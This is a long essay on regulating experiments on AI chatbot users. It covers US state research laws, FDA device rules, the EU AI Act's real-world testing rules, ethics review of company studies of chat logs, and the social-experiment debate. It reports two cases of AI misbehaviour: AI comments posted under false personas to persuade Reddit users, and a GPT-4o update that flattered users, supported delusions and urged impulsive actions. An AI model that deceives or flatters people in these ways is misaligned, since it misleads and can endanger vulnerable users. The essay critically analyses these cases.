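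Maryland's attorney general can ask a court to stop unlawful research. However, the 2005 text in Justia's *Maryland Health* bars the office from duplicating a federal agency's enforcement, or from suing if a federal agency has decided that an investigation is not warranted. In a letter written five months before the law took effect, assistant attorney general Jack Schwartz told OHRP that his office would forward complaints about violations of the federal regulations and defer to OHRP if it asserted jurisdiction (Schwartz, 2002). OHRP normally has no jurisdiction over a study without federal support, so the state would have to act on its own for most company research.

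### The complaint against Facebook and OkCupid

In September 2014 Grimmelmann and Leslie Meltzer Henry, a fellow law professor at the University of Maryland, sent a letter to Douglas Gansler, then the state's attorney general. According to MediaPost's *Law Profs Say Facebook, OkCupid's Secret Experiments Violate Maryland Law*, they argued that Facebook and OkCupid had done research on people in Maryland without describing the experiments to them, disclosing the risks or letting them opt out. They wanted Gansler to seek a court order barring the companies from further experiments on users without informed consent.

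Maryland also requires IRBs to show their minutes, with confidential parts removed, to anyone who asks. Grimmelmann had asked both companies for theirs. Facebook refused and OkCupid did not answer. According to CBS News' *Md. To Review OKCupid, Facebook Consumer Studies*, he took this as an admission that neither had an IRB. A company might have had a board and kept its minutes secret, but that would have broken the disclosure rule.

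Facebook replied that neither the federal nor the state requirements applied to "research conducted under these circumstances". In *Why Can't We Be Friends?*, Schroeder (2016) reports from an interview with the company's deputy chief privacy officer that Facebook regarded the experiment as product testing. Schroeder considers this Facebook's best defense. The Maryland statute contains no exception for product testing, although Schroeder writes that it does. A product test falls outside the statute only if it was not designed to produce generalizable knowledge and therefore is not research under the federal definition.

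Facebook would have had trouble showing this. The same officer told Schroeder that the company wanted to check reports that using Facebook made people less happy. That is a reasonable question for a company to ask about its product, but the published study presented its results as evidence of how emotions spread among people. OkCupid had a better argument for most of what it did, since it was largely checking whether its matching system worked.

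It is also unclear whether the research took place in Maryland. The attorney general's summary describes the law as covering research "conducted in Maryland", and Facebook's staff worked elsewhere. But the experiment included so many people that some were almost certainly in Maryland when they saw the altered pages. A court could reasonably hold that the research happened there, because the law is meant to protect subjects. It might also have to consider how far the US Constitution lets one state regulate a business that operates nationally.

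No court ruled on these questions. Gansler told the Associated Press that his office would review the allegations and wanted to meet the companies. He said they had already stopped, and that he wanted to know whether they had given users enough notice and whether they planned to do something similar again. He seems to have treated the matter more as a consumer privacy problem than as a breach of research law. He left office the following January, apparently without suing either company.

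Techdirt's *Law Professor Claims Any Internet Company 'Research' On Users Without Review Board* (2014) objected that the professors' reading would make very basic experiments legally risky in many kinds of industries. This is partly right, because the line between product testing and research meant to produce generalizable knowledge is unclear. But a shop that compares two window displays only to decide which to keep is probably not doing research under the federal definition. Even a study that does count might qualify for a waiver of consent, and a company without its own board could hire one of the commercial IRBs that already review drug trials.

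If the law covers a study, a university can't avoid review by having a company do the work, because the company has the same duties. Grimmelmann (2015), in *The Law and Ethics of Experiments on Social Media Users*, calls trying to avoid review this way "IRB laundering".

Under Maryland's law, an AI company would probably need an IRB's approval to give randomly chosen Marylanders a friendlier chatbot and study whether people become attached to such systems. The company could leave Maryland users out of the study, which would protect them but change nothing for users elsewhere. The law would not apply if the company gave everyone in the state the friendlier chatbot and did no study.

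### The narrower laws in New York and California

New York's 1975 law requires written consent and review committee approval for medical, scientific or psychological research, including privately funded research. It applies only to research that involves a "physical or psychological intervention by the researcher upon the body of the subject". The phrase "upon the body" makes the law a poor fit for a chatbot. A lawyer could still argue that it applies, because words on a screen can affect someone's mood and the law would not mention psychological interventions if it covered only physical contact. The law also exempts research that is subject to federal rules and complies with them.

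California's 1978 law covers medical experiments, which include cutting or damaging tissue, using drugs or devices on people in medical research in ways that don't benefit them, and testing investigational drugs or devices. Subjects must receive a written list of their rights and can claim damages if the person responsible fails to get proper consent. The law doesn't cover a typical test of two chatbot versions, even though most big AI developers have their headquarters in California, because such a test isn't a medical experiment.

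| State | What the law covers | Test of a friendlier chatbot | Trial of a chatbot for treating depression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maryland | All human-subjects research, as federally defined | Covered if designed to produce generalizable knowledge | Covered on the same condition |
| New York | Research that intervenes "upon the body" | Probably not covered | Doubtful |
| California | Medical experiments | Not covered | Probably covered if the chatbot is an investigational medical device |

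### When a chatbot is a medical device

The FDA's consent and IRB rules apply to a "clinical investigation", which is an experiment that involves a human subject and a test article, such as a drug or medical device. The experiment must also either require prior submission to the FDA or produce results that someone intends to submit to the agency, or hold for its inspection, as part of an application. The results don't have to apply to anyone outside the study, so a company that only wants to know whether its own device works is still conducting a clinical investigation if its experiment meets these conditions.

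A separate set of regulations, Part 812, governs studies of whether a device is safe and effective. It applies regardless of who pays for the study or where it takes place (Evans 2025, *Ethical Oversight and Social Licensing of Portable MRI Research*). If a study poses significant risk, both the FDA and an IRB must approve the plan. Studies with less risk need an IRB's approval and participants' consent but not the FDA's advance permission, and some low-risk diagnostic tests are exempt.

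Evans also explains that researchers who use a device as a tool to study something else generally don't come under Part 812, unless the study in effect also tests how well the device works or uses it in a way that creates significant risk. The FDA judges that risk by the proposed use. For example, it regards menstrual tampons as low-risk devices, but Evans points out that a study that pushed them far up people's noses could be dangerous.

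The same chatbot could therefore pose little risk in a study of mild stress and significant risk in a study of suicidal patients. Researchers who used an authorized therapy chatbot only to study how people talk about grief might not need FDA permission, but they would be more likely to need it if they also measured whether the conversations relieved depression.

All this assumes that the chatbot is a device. Software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat, cure or prevent a disease, with some statutory exceptions. The FDA judges intent from advertising and other evidence. Software meant only to encourage a healthy lifestyle, with no connection to a disease, is not a device.

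In November 2025 the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee met to discuss mental health devices that use generative AI. By then the agency had authorized more than 1,000 devices that use AI, but no generative AI device for mental health. The committee discussed a hypothetical therapy chatbot that doctors would prescribe to adults with depression. Its advice did not bind the FDA. In January 2026 the agency revised its guidance on general wellness products, and continued to treat low-risk products for purposes such as relaxation or stress management differently from products that claim to treat a disorder. Neither the meeting nor the revised guidance created separate rules for general-purpose chatbots that people use for emotional support.

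Two companies could therefore build on the same model and have very different duties. One advertises its chatbot as a treatment for depression, so a trial of it needs IRB review, informed consent and perhaps FDA approval. The other sells a companion for everyday stress and may be able to test new versions on its customers without meeting any of these requirements, even if many of them are depressed. Its customers may face as much risk as the first company's patients. A disclaimer is not decisive if the rest of the marketing promises treatment, but a company that makes no medical claims has a good chance of falling outside these rules.

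The FDA's approach still has an advantage over the Common Rule. For software sold as a treatment for depression, it is harder to release the product lawfully without testing it than to test it. A company can't avoid oversight by skipping the trial, because the FDA normally has to authorize the product before it goes on sale and usually wants evidence from a trial.

### Real-world testing under the EU AI Act

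The AI Act, which the European Union adopted in 2024, puts its strictest requirements on "high-risk" systems. One of its lists, Annex III, covers uses such as screening job applicants, scoring people for credit, marking exams and deciding who receives public benefits. Article 60 lets a developer try out a system on this list in real conditions before putting it on the market, without first meeting all the requirements for a finished product. It may do so inside a supervised program called a regulatory sandbox, which has its own rules, or outside one under these conditions:

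- The developer writes a testing plan and submits it to the national market surveillance authority. Unless national law requires express permission, silence for 30 days counts as approval.
- It registers the test in an EU database. Tests in sensitive fields such as policing go into a section that the public can't see.
- The test lasts no longer than necessary, and at most six months. The developer can extend it by up to six more if it notifies the authority and explains why.
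- Qualified people oversee the test, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard whatever the system predicts, recommends or decides.
- People who are vulnerable because of age or disability receive appropriate protection.

The people tested must also give informed consent under Article 61. The developer must first explain in clear terms the test's purpose, how long it will last, what inconvenience it may cause, and how to ask for a decision to be reversed or disregarded. It must date and document the consent and give each person a copy. Participants can withdraw at any time without giving a reason and ask the developer to delete their personal data. Police tests can go ahead without consent if asking for it would prevent the test, but then the test must not harm the people involved, and their data must be deleted afterward.

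Article 2 excludes two kinds of research from the Act. The first exclusion covers systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. The second covers research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market, but expressly leaves out testing in real-world conditions. The Act therefore does not apply when a developer tests a hiring program in its own offices on old or invented applications, but it does apply when the developer tests the program on real job applicants.

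Mollen (2025), in *LLMs beyond the lab*, writes that laws such as the AI Act exempt real-world research from many regulatory requirements. He cites a 2023 analysis, written before legislators had agreed on the final text. He is right that such research is exempt from the full requirements for high-risk products, but the final Act requires a plan, supervision and consent instead.

### Consent to the test but not to the release

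Suppose a developer tests its hiring software on 200 applicants to one employer. Each applicant must agree in advance and can leave the test at any time. After the test, the developer completes the checks that the Act requires and sells the software to a thousand employers. Those employers must tell applicants that a high-risk system will make or assist decisions about them. Applicants can ask for an explanation of certain decisions, but the Act doesn't require their consent or give them a general right to refuse the assessment.

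There is a reasonable argument for this difference. Before releasing a high-risk system, a developer must manage its risks, check the quality of its data, provide for human oversight and assess whether the system meets the Act's standards. A system still being tested may not have passed these checks. But developers of hiring software usually carry out the assessment themselves, so the software may be released without anyone independent having found it safe. Mistakes made by the released software will also affect many more people than the test did.

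In this example, the requirement that the test's decisions be reversible may protect people more than consent does. Someone who needs a job may fear that refusing will count against her, even though the Act says it must not. If she agrees for that reason, the test's decisions about her must still be reversible.

Mollen gives a good reason not to discourage such tests. Laboratory benchmarks may check only for abilities that developers already know about, and can be a poor guide to how a language model will behave when real people use it. Yet the consent rule gives a developer some incentive to complete the paperwork early and study the system after release, because Article 60 covers tests before a system goes on the market. An employer that already uses the finished software could therefore compare two settings on different applicants without getting the consent that Article 61 requires. Data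 protection law and national rules on research ethics might still apply, and a substantial change to the system would require a new assessment.

### Application dates and general-purpose models

The duties for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on July 27, 2026, as the National Law Review reported that month. It postponed the duties to December 2, 2027, for the uses in Annex III, and to August 2, 2028, for AI that is part of regulated products such as machinery.

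Articles 60 and 61 are in a different chapter, and the European Commission's original proposal for the omnibus did not delay them, so they have probably applied since August 2, 2026. Their practical effect is uncertain, though, until the rules that classify systems as high-risk are in force. Until December 2027, developers have little reason to use Article 60, because they can put hiring software on the market without meeting the postponed requirements. Systems already on sale by then will mostly be exempt from those requirements until their design changes significantly, which gives developers a reason to release early instead of running a supervised test.

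The Act covers general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, in a separate chapter whose duties began to apply in August 2025. That chapter requires documentation and, for the most capable models, safety evaluations, but it does not require consent from people on whom a company tests a model. Article 60 concerns only high-risk systems. A chatbot built on a general-purpose model could come under it if the developer intends the chatbot for a use listed in Annex III, such as ranking job applicants. A company that gives half its European users a friendlier version of an ordinary chatbot does not need their consent under Article 61, whether it does so before or after general release.

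## Ethics review of AI companies' studies of user conversations

AI companies publish some of what they learn from users' conversations. These studies fit the definition of research better than anything else developers do with their users, because they aim to find out how people in general use chatbots and how chatbots affect them. The researchers draw samples, test their measurements and publish the results for other scientists to use. But the company usually pays for the work itself, so the law doesn't require an IRB to approve it, except in a few places such as Maryland. Whether anyone independent reviews a study depends mostly on the company and on any university that takes part.

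### OpenAI's study of how people use ChatGPT

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) studied people on ChatGPT's consumer plans. The team, from OpenAI, Duke and Harvard, sampled one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations between May 2024 and June 2025. They also analyzed 1.58 million messages from about 130,000 users whose employment and education details a vendor had gathered from public sources.

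Nobody on the research team saw the content of users' messages. Software removed identifying details, and language models then sorted the messages, for example by topic and by whether they concerned paid work. The researchers checked the sorting against human judgments of WildChat, a public collection of conversations whose users had agreed to share them for research. The employment data stayed in a "clean room", a computer system that ran only pre-approved calculations and gave no results for groups of fewer than 100 users.

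The sample excluded users who had opted out of model training on their messages, users who gave their age as under 18, and deleted conversations. Other users with accounts in good standing were eligible by default, and the paper cites OpenAI's privacy policy as the basis for the analysis. Respecting the training opt-out was sensible, but agreeing to training isn't the same as agreeing to research. Someone may be happy for a model to learn from her questions about tax forms without expecting researchers to compare her messages with her occupation.

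According to the acknowledgments, Harvard's IRB approved the study. The acknowledgments include the approval number but don't specify whether the full board reviewed the study or whether the board waived consent. Even so, Harvard's board did more than Cornell's had done for Facebook's emotion experiment.

### OpenAI and MIT on emotional use

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025) combines two studies by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab with very different consent procedures.

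For the analysis of platform logs, the researchers ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million conversations to look for signs such as loneliness, emotional dependence or the use of pet names. Once someone ranked among the day's 1,000 heaviest users of ChatGPT's advanced voice mode, the classifiers processed that person's voice conversations for the rest of the study. The researchers also showed users a pop-up survey that asked, for instance, whether they considered ChatGPT a friend. They linked the 4,076 responses to internal user identifiers, which let them compare answers with conversations for about 400 people.

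No human read these conversations, and the study kept only the classifiers' labels. The paper's appendix on privacy cites OpenAI's user data policy but does not name an ethics board. The survey was voluntary, but people who answered its 11 questions did not necessarily agree to have their answers compared with their private conversations with the chatbot.

The other study was a randomized trial, which 981 of 2,539 recruits completed. Each participant used a special ChatGPT account for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) and a type of conversation (personal, impersonal or free). OpenAI and MIT obtained approval from WCG IRB, a commercial review board, and participants gave explicit informed consent. According to the trial's paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025),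 the consent covered their conversations, and OpenAI removed any identifying details before passing the data to MIT. A later paper, *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), cites the same approval number for one of its studies.

Phang and colleagues didn't run the trial on ordinary users because they think a company should tell users about any experiment on their emotional well-being and include only those who choose to join. This is more than the law usually requires. Their rule would also apply to product tests, so OpenAI would need users' agreement before giving some of them a warmer chatbot to see whether they became more attached to it.

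A good reason to treat the two studies differently is that changing how a chatbot behaves can hurt someone in a way that counting old messages can't. But people may object to a company searching their conversations for loneliness, even if the search doesn't change anything for them.

### Clio and the studies built on it

Anthropic's main tool for studying user conversations is Clio, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) tested on a million conversations from the free and Pro versions of Claude. A language model summarizes each conversation, leaving out private details. Software puts similar summaries into groups and discards groups with too few users or conversations. A model then describes each remaining group, and another check removes any description that still contains private information. Analysts see the descriptions instead of the conversations.

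The researchers audited a run on 5,000 conversations and found no private data in the final groups. They acknowledge that they can't mathematically guarantee privacy, and that a summary could reveal something sensitive about a whole community without identifying anyone in it.

Tamkin and colleagues rely on Anthropic's privacy policy, which lets the company analyze aggregated and anonymized conversations. In a section on ethics, they discuss threats to privacy, wrongful action against users, misuse of Clio and loss of trust, and conclude that Clio's benefits for safety and public knowledge justify it. Their reasons are serious, but an IRB exists so that the people who want to do a study aren't the only ones who judge it.

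Anthropic also uses Clio to find people who break its rules. When it does, it turns off the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and lets authorized staff trace results back to accounts. The anonymity of the research depends on the settings Anthropic chooses, because the company still holds the original conversations.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Clio to search 1.5 million consumer conversations from December 12 to 19, 2025, for ones in which Claude might distort users' beliefs, make value judgments for them or take over personal decisions. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations and another rated the rest. About 0.076% carried a severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality. The paper's opening note on data states that "No user data was viewed without permission". It doesn't explain how users gave that permission or mention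 an ethics board.

About one conversation in 300, or roughly 5,000 in the sample, showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for instance in acute crisis. A university board would probably ask investigators who search for people in crisis what they plan to do when they find some. The method is designed to stop researchers from identifying anyone, so they can't do much for a particular person. Anthropic has separate safety systems that might be able to help, but a board could reasonably ask how those systems relate to the research.

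People sometimes read user conversations even when the analysis is automated. Chatterji and colleagues note that an earlier Anthropic study of how people use Claude at work included manual checks of 100 conversations flagged for review and 100 chosen at random.

In a similar Microsoft study, *Working with AI* (2025), Tomlinson and colleagues analyzed 200,000 anonymized Copilot conversations from the first nine months of 2024 to find out which occupations' tasks people were using it for. Microsoft has its own federally registered IRB, and Mary Gray, the anthropologist who challenged Meyer over product tests, has chaired it. A company board may understand the data better than an outside one, but it shares the company's interests. To limit this problem, federal rules require every IRB to have at least one member with no other tie to the institution.

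### Studies that ask for conversations

Researchers outside these companies usually can't get the logs, so they ask users to donate their histories. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) recruited people online, informed them of the risks, and paid them $5 for their conversations and smaller sums for other files. For *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026), people chose to share their ChatGPT or Gemini histories through a data company that paid them.

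*Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) examined what AI systems can work out about people from their chats with the names removed. A university IRB approved the study, and participants knew its purpose when they agreed to take part. The researchers also recorded Indian participants' caste but left it out of the analysis because it was so sensitive.

University researchers sometimes seek ethics approval even for studies with no participants. Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026) obtained it from the University of Bath for *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, which compares five AI companies' published terms of service.

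| Study | Conversations | Basis for using them | Ethics review reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatterji and colleagues | About 1.1 million, plus messages from 130,000 users | Privacy policy; training opt-outs left out | Harvard IRB approval |
| Phang and colleagues, platform logs | Over 3 million | User data policy | No board named in the privacy appendix |
| Phang and colleagues, trial | 31,857 from 981 people | Informed consent | WCG IRB approval |
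| Tamkin and colleagues | 1 million | Privacy policy | Researchers' own ethics discussion |
| Sharma and colleagues | 1.5 million | Clio's privacy method; "permission" for any viewing | No board named in the opening data note |
| *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* | Donated histories | Informed consent | University IRB approval |

Recruiting people who consent to a study can be expensive. OpenAI and MIT paid each person who finished their trial $100, or about $98,000 in all, whereas Tamkin and colleagues estimate that running Clio on 100,000 conversations costs about $49. People who sell their chat histories may also differ from those who won't, particularly if the histories are embarrassing. A random sample of logs represents ordinary use more accurately, which is the best scientific argument for studying logs without asking each user.

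### How a study can avoid full review

Several ordinary decisions can together keep a study of conversations away from a full ethics board:

1. The company already has the conversations from running its service, so nobody has to recruit participants. If it also pays for the study, the Common Rule usually doesn't apply.
2. Software removes names and sorts the conversations, so no person reads them.
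3. The researchers keep only categories and totals.
4. Any university partners receive only those totals, and their university may decide that they aren't doing research on human subjects.
5. If a university board does consider the study, it may find it exempt as secondary research, or waive consent because the risk is minimal.

Some of these steps would be weaker than they look if the Common Rule applied. A company that runs a classifier over conversations linked to accounts is using identifiable private information, even if no employee reads them. Sending a university only totals may not be enough either. Under OHRP's guidance on coded data, someone who supplies data becomes an investigator if they also help analyze it or write the paper. Company employees often co-author these papers, and their company can identify the users.

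The log analysis by Phang and colleagues kept internal user identifiers and included a survey, so the exemption for secondary research probably wouldn't have covered the whole project.

Jacob Metcalf and Kate Crawford warned of this kind of gap in 2016, in *Where are human subjects in Big Data research?* US regulators were then revising the Common Rule and proposed to exclude much research on existing data, especially public data. Metcalf and Crawford argued that the rules had grown out of medicine, where investigators usually endanger people by doing something to them. Data scientists may never meet the people they study, but can harm them by combining or analyzing information that seemed harmless when collected. One of their examples was a study that used public records and the locations of artworks to suggest who the anonymous artist Banksy was. Chatbot conversations are more private than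 those records, but the warning also applies to them because companies can use old conversations to answer questions that users never imagined.

### What privacy measures leave unsettled

These measures prevent employees from browsing users' private conversations, and someone who obtained the published results would learn little about any individual. However, *CLIOPATRA* (2026) argues that even Clio's summaries can leak private information.

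Consent is a separate issue from privacy, because a person can object to taking part in a study even if nobody will ever identify her. She may dislike its purpose, for example. For consent, companies rely on policies that users accept when they sign up, but Davidson and colleagues point out that people tend not to read such policies, which have become longer and harder to understand over the past 20 years.

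The survey *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) found that both consent and anonymity significantly affected whether people thought a use of chatbot data was appropriate. Among respondents, 47% had used ChatGPT for health advice and 27% for mental health support. When developers study chat logs, they take anonymity seriously but do much less about consent.

Companies can also use this kind of analysis to sell products. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, it said that over 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT about health and wellness, citing its "de-identified analysis of conversations". A user might accept research on public health but object to market research based on her symptoms.

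A company could respect more of these preferences by giving users a separate setting for published research, with a short explanation of what the research involves. Some people would opt out, which would make the sample less representative. But OpenAI already excluded users who had opted out of training, and still had more than a million conversations to study.

### What journals and conferences ask

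Journal editors can require authors to report on ethics review even when the law doesn't. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors asks authors who report human data to state whether a review committee assessed the work. It also says that a review committee's approval doesn't stop editors from judging the conduct of a study for themselves.

Computer science conferences mostly use the tools Pournaras describes, namely impact statements, checklists and codes of ethics. These can lead reviewers to refer a paper to an ethics committee. Authors who submit to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, report on a checklist whether they described the risks to participants and obtained IRB approval or its equivalent. The Association for Computational Linguistics has a similar checklist, on which authors also report how they obtained consent from people whose data they use.

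Authors have to explain themselves when they answer these questions, but by then the study is finished and it is too late to ask users first. Authors can also answer that the question doesn't apply because they didn't study human subjects, which lets them settle the dispute over definitions in their own case. A company that publishes only on its own website doesn't have to answer the questions.

### The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit

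Review by a committee doesn't guarantee that a study is acceptable. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly tested whether AI could change people's minds on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with about 3.8 million members where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The researchers posted more than a thousand AI-written comments from accounts that appeared to belong to ordinary users, although the forum's rules banned undisclosed AI comments.

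Some of the comments were written under false identities, including those of a rape victim, a trauma counselor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some replies, the researchers first used another model to infer the recipient's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts. In a draft, the researchers reported that the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones.

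A faculty ethics committee had considered the plan in April 2024. According to the university, the committee told the researchers that the project was exceptionally challenging and advised them to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible, and follow the platform's rules. This advice wasn't binding. The forum's moderators also complained that the researchers had switched to personalized arguments without consulting the committee again.

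When the moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025, users were furious and Reddit threatened legal action. The researchers replied that they had checked each comment before posting it, and that they couldn't have run a realistic test if users had known about it. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning and promised stricter review. The researchers decided not to publish.

The A/B illusion doesn't explain this reaction well. Pretending to be a rape victim to win arguments would be deceptive even outside an experiment, much as OkCupid's false match scores would have been wrong without a test. The best defense of the experiment is that others may already be using AI to manipulate people online, and the public needs to know how well it works. That is a good reason to study persuasion, but it does little to justify inventing traumatic histories.

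The committee had identified the main problems but, unlike a US IRB applying the Common Rule, couldn't make the researchers fix them. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had used a less harmful design, testing its models' persuasiveness on posts copied from the same forum without sending the AI's replies to the people who wrote them.

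## Whether a model release is an experiment on the public

US law rarely treats the release of an AI model as research, but the release may still be an experiment in the moral sense. Developers often learn how a new model affects people only by releasing it and studying what happens. Critics conclude that companies are testing their products on a public that never agreed to it. Others reply that everything new has uncertain effects, so calling a release an experiment adds nothing.

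### Learning by releasing

OpenAI calls its approach "iterative deployment". The company releases a model, watches how people use it and applies what it learns to the next version. It has argued that laboratory tests can't anticipate every use, and that gradual releases give society time to adapt.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company monitors and updates the models in ChatGPT after release. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 and released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness over the next year. The company tracks users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between two answers shown side by side, and how they use the service. If a version behaves badly, OpenAI can retrain it, restore an earlier one, or rewrite the system prompt, which is the set of instructions the model receives with every conversation.

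OpenAI says "real-world use helps us spot problems and understand what matters most to users". For instance, it noticed that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. Pournaras points out that academics who study a released model also give the developer free feedback, while the developer takes no responsibility for their studies.

Mollen agrees that developers need to learn from real use. A benchmark meant to measure fairness may lack a clear account of what fairness is, and testing a model in isolation can't show how many jobs it will replace. Developers also can't fully explain how large models work, or reliably predict what a larger one will be able to do.

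He then examines the ethical problems of such research. If researchers don't know who is using a system, they can't give vulnerable people extra protection or compensate those it harms. Employees can't easily avoid a system their employer is testing. Companies may run tests in places with weak rules. They also choose which questions to study, so they may learn how to keep customers without learning what the public needs to know.

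Mollen also doubts that discovering a harm will always lead to a fix, because engineers can't redesign a language model in response to one bad result as they could a toaster. A school that pays for access to someone else's model can't change it at all. He considers two compatible remedies. Mandatory review would give companies a firm reason to comply but could turn into box-ticking. Ethics training and voluntary guidelines might make researchers care more, but they would protect nobody if a company ignored them.

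In *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Linnet Taylor calls generative AI an extreme case of "unregulated experimentation-as-innovation", with no formal mechanism for considering harm. She connects this to the software industry's habit of "continual beta", in which a company never finishes a product but keeps changing it while observing its users. In her view, regulators wrongly make individuals responsible for using AI safely when they are the subjects of someone else's experiment.

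One of Taylor's examples is the testing of biometric and payment systems in refugee camps, where people have little power to refuse. This is clearly experimentation, because someone chose both the test and the people. Her examples of harm from generative AI are students cheating with ChatGPT and lawyers filing briefs that cite invented cases. These are effects of releasing chatbots, but nobody released them to test for these effects. They are results of an experiment only if introducing a technology with unknown effects is itself an experiment.

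Her claim about mechanisms is also too strong if it includes what companies do themselves, since OpenAI runs safety tests before a launch. The claim is fairer if it means that no independent body is required to weigh the harms first.

### Technology as a social experiment

Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger proposed in their 1983 textbook *Ethics in Engineering* that engineering is a form of social experimentation, because engineers can't be sure what a product will do in use. They concluded that the people affected should give informed consent. Where nobody could ask each person, they would accept consent from a group representing people with similar interests and exposure to risk, provided developers published what a rational person would need to know in understandable terms.

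Mollen explicitly sets this wider idea aside, but van de Poel develops it in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2015). He calls a technology experimental if people have too little experience of operating it to judge its benefits and risks. Google Glass was experimental in this sense, unlike a bridge of a familiar design. A technology can also be experimental in only some respects. In fifty years of nuclear power, engineers have learned a lot about running reactors but little about storing waste safely for 10,000 years. Similarly, a chatbot could be well understood as a programming aid but experimental as a companion for lonely people.

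Van de Poel thinks informed consent is the wrong standard for most technologies. If everyone affected by a chemical plant had to agree to it, one person could veto it however much others would gain. Martin and Schinzinger don't make clear whether their representative group would have to be unanimous. The information a rational person would need to consent may also not exist yet.

He therefore looked for broader principles in three sets of rules for research on people: the Nuremberg Code, the Declaration of Helsinki and the Common Rule. He sorted their requirements under four principles of bioethics and adapted them to technology, which gave him sixteen conditions:

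- **Avoiding harm:** Developers use other reasonable ways to learn about the risks first, monitor the results while protecting privacy, and stay able and willing to stop. They also contain risks, expand in deliberate steps, avoid making the technology hard to abandon, and don't weaken society's ability to cope with surprises.
- **Doing good:** It is reasonable to expect social benefits, and it is clear who is responsible for running, monitoring and stopping the experiment.
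- **Respecting autonomy:** People know about the experiment, can influence it and can withdraw, and a democratically legitimized body approves it.
- **Justice:** Vulnerable people stay out of the experiment, get extra protection or particularly benefit from it. Hazards and benefits are fairly distributed, and harm is reversible or the people harmed receive compensation.

Van de Poel replaces individual consent with democratic approval, and several of his other conditions are meant to stop a majority from sacrificing a few people. He doesn't require the expected benefits to outweigh the risks, because nobody can calculate that balance for a truly new technology. He also says that the conditions are not a checklist and that stronger moral reasons can override them. This flexibility is sensible in a public debate, but a company judging its own model could use it to excuse almost any release.

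### Objections to the label

The philosopher Martin Peterson thinks it is pointless to describe new technologies as social experiments. Van de Poel restates Peterson's objection in *Why New Technologies Should be Conceived as Social Experiments* (2013). The approach replaces the question of whether a technology is ethically acceptable with the question of whether an experiment with it is acceptable, but someone who can't answer the first question about nuclear power may find the second just as hard. Peterson later criticized three possible motivations for the idea in *What is the Point of Thinking of New Technologies as Social Experiments?* (2017).

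Van de Poel's conditions offer a partial answer, because some of them can be checked without predicting the future. In 2022, anyone could ask whether OpenAI was measuring ChatGPT's effect on lonely people and was able to reverse a bad change, even though nobody could know what the effect would be. According to a research project described by 4TU, a federation of Dutch technical universities, supporters and opponents of a technology both tend to treat its introduction as a one-off decision, when society could keep revising it. But people can ask a company to monitor a release without calling it an experiment. Peterson's textbook, published by Oxford University Press, notes that the idea has never had a formal test in any institution.

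The other objection is that the label covers everything. Mollen lists the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson among critics who think that people have stretched the concept of experimentation until it has no analytical value. Hansson's *Experiments* (2015) defines an experiment as an intervention set up so that other people can repeat it and at least some aspects of the outcome are predictable. A cook who tries a new recipe is experimenting in the everyday sense, but not by this definition.

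Cleveland State University's *Experimental Technology & The Principles of Engineering Ethics* accepts that even a new bridge is somewhat experimental. It argues that engineering experiments need strict ethical controls because medical experiments have them. The argument goes too far if it means equally strict controls for every product with some uncertainty, and it doesn't specify how much uncertainty should trigger them.

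Hansson describes how Israel raised the speed limit between cities from 90 to 100 kilometers per hour in 1993, and then to 110 in 1995. The head of the road safety authority called this an "experiment", but it lacked the safeguards that normally go with one. There was no study design, no plan for judging the results and no rule for stopping early. Physicians asked for the kind of ethical review that medical experiments get, and officials ignored them. According to Hansson, more people died on the roads as a result.

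The question is clearer if we ask separately whether a company is comparing versions of a model to learn something and whether it is exposing people to effects it doesn't understand, because it can do either without the other.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI trains its chatbots partly by scoring their answers and making high-scoring answers more likely. The scores combine several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. For an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes favor an answer because it agrees with them. This signal and several other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main signal that kept flattery in check.

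OpenAI put the new version through its usual checks. Results from automated tests of mathematics, coding and conversation generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, although OpenAI also tested answers to questions about subjects such as suicide. No launch test measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, even though staff had been discussing that risk for some time. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but users in a small A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI chose to launch the model based on the test results, despite the testers' unease.

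The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. OpenAI expected the change to be subtle and didn't announce it beforehand. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread complaints that ChatGPT was praising almost any idea and supporting delusions. OpenAI later acknowledged that the model had also fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

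Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the withdrawal, puts ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million, though some of them won't have used the new version before OpenAI withdrew it.

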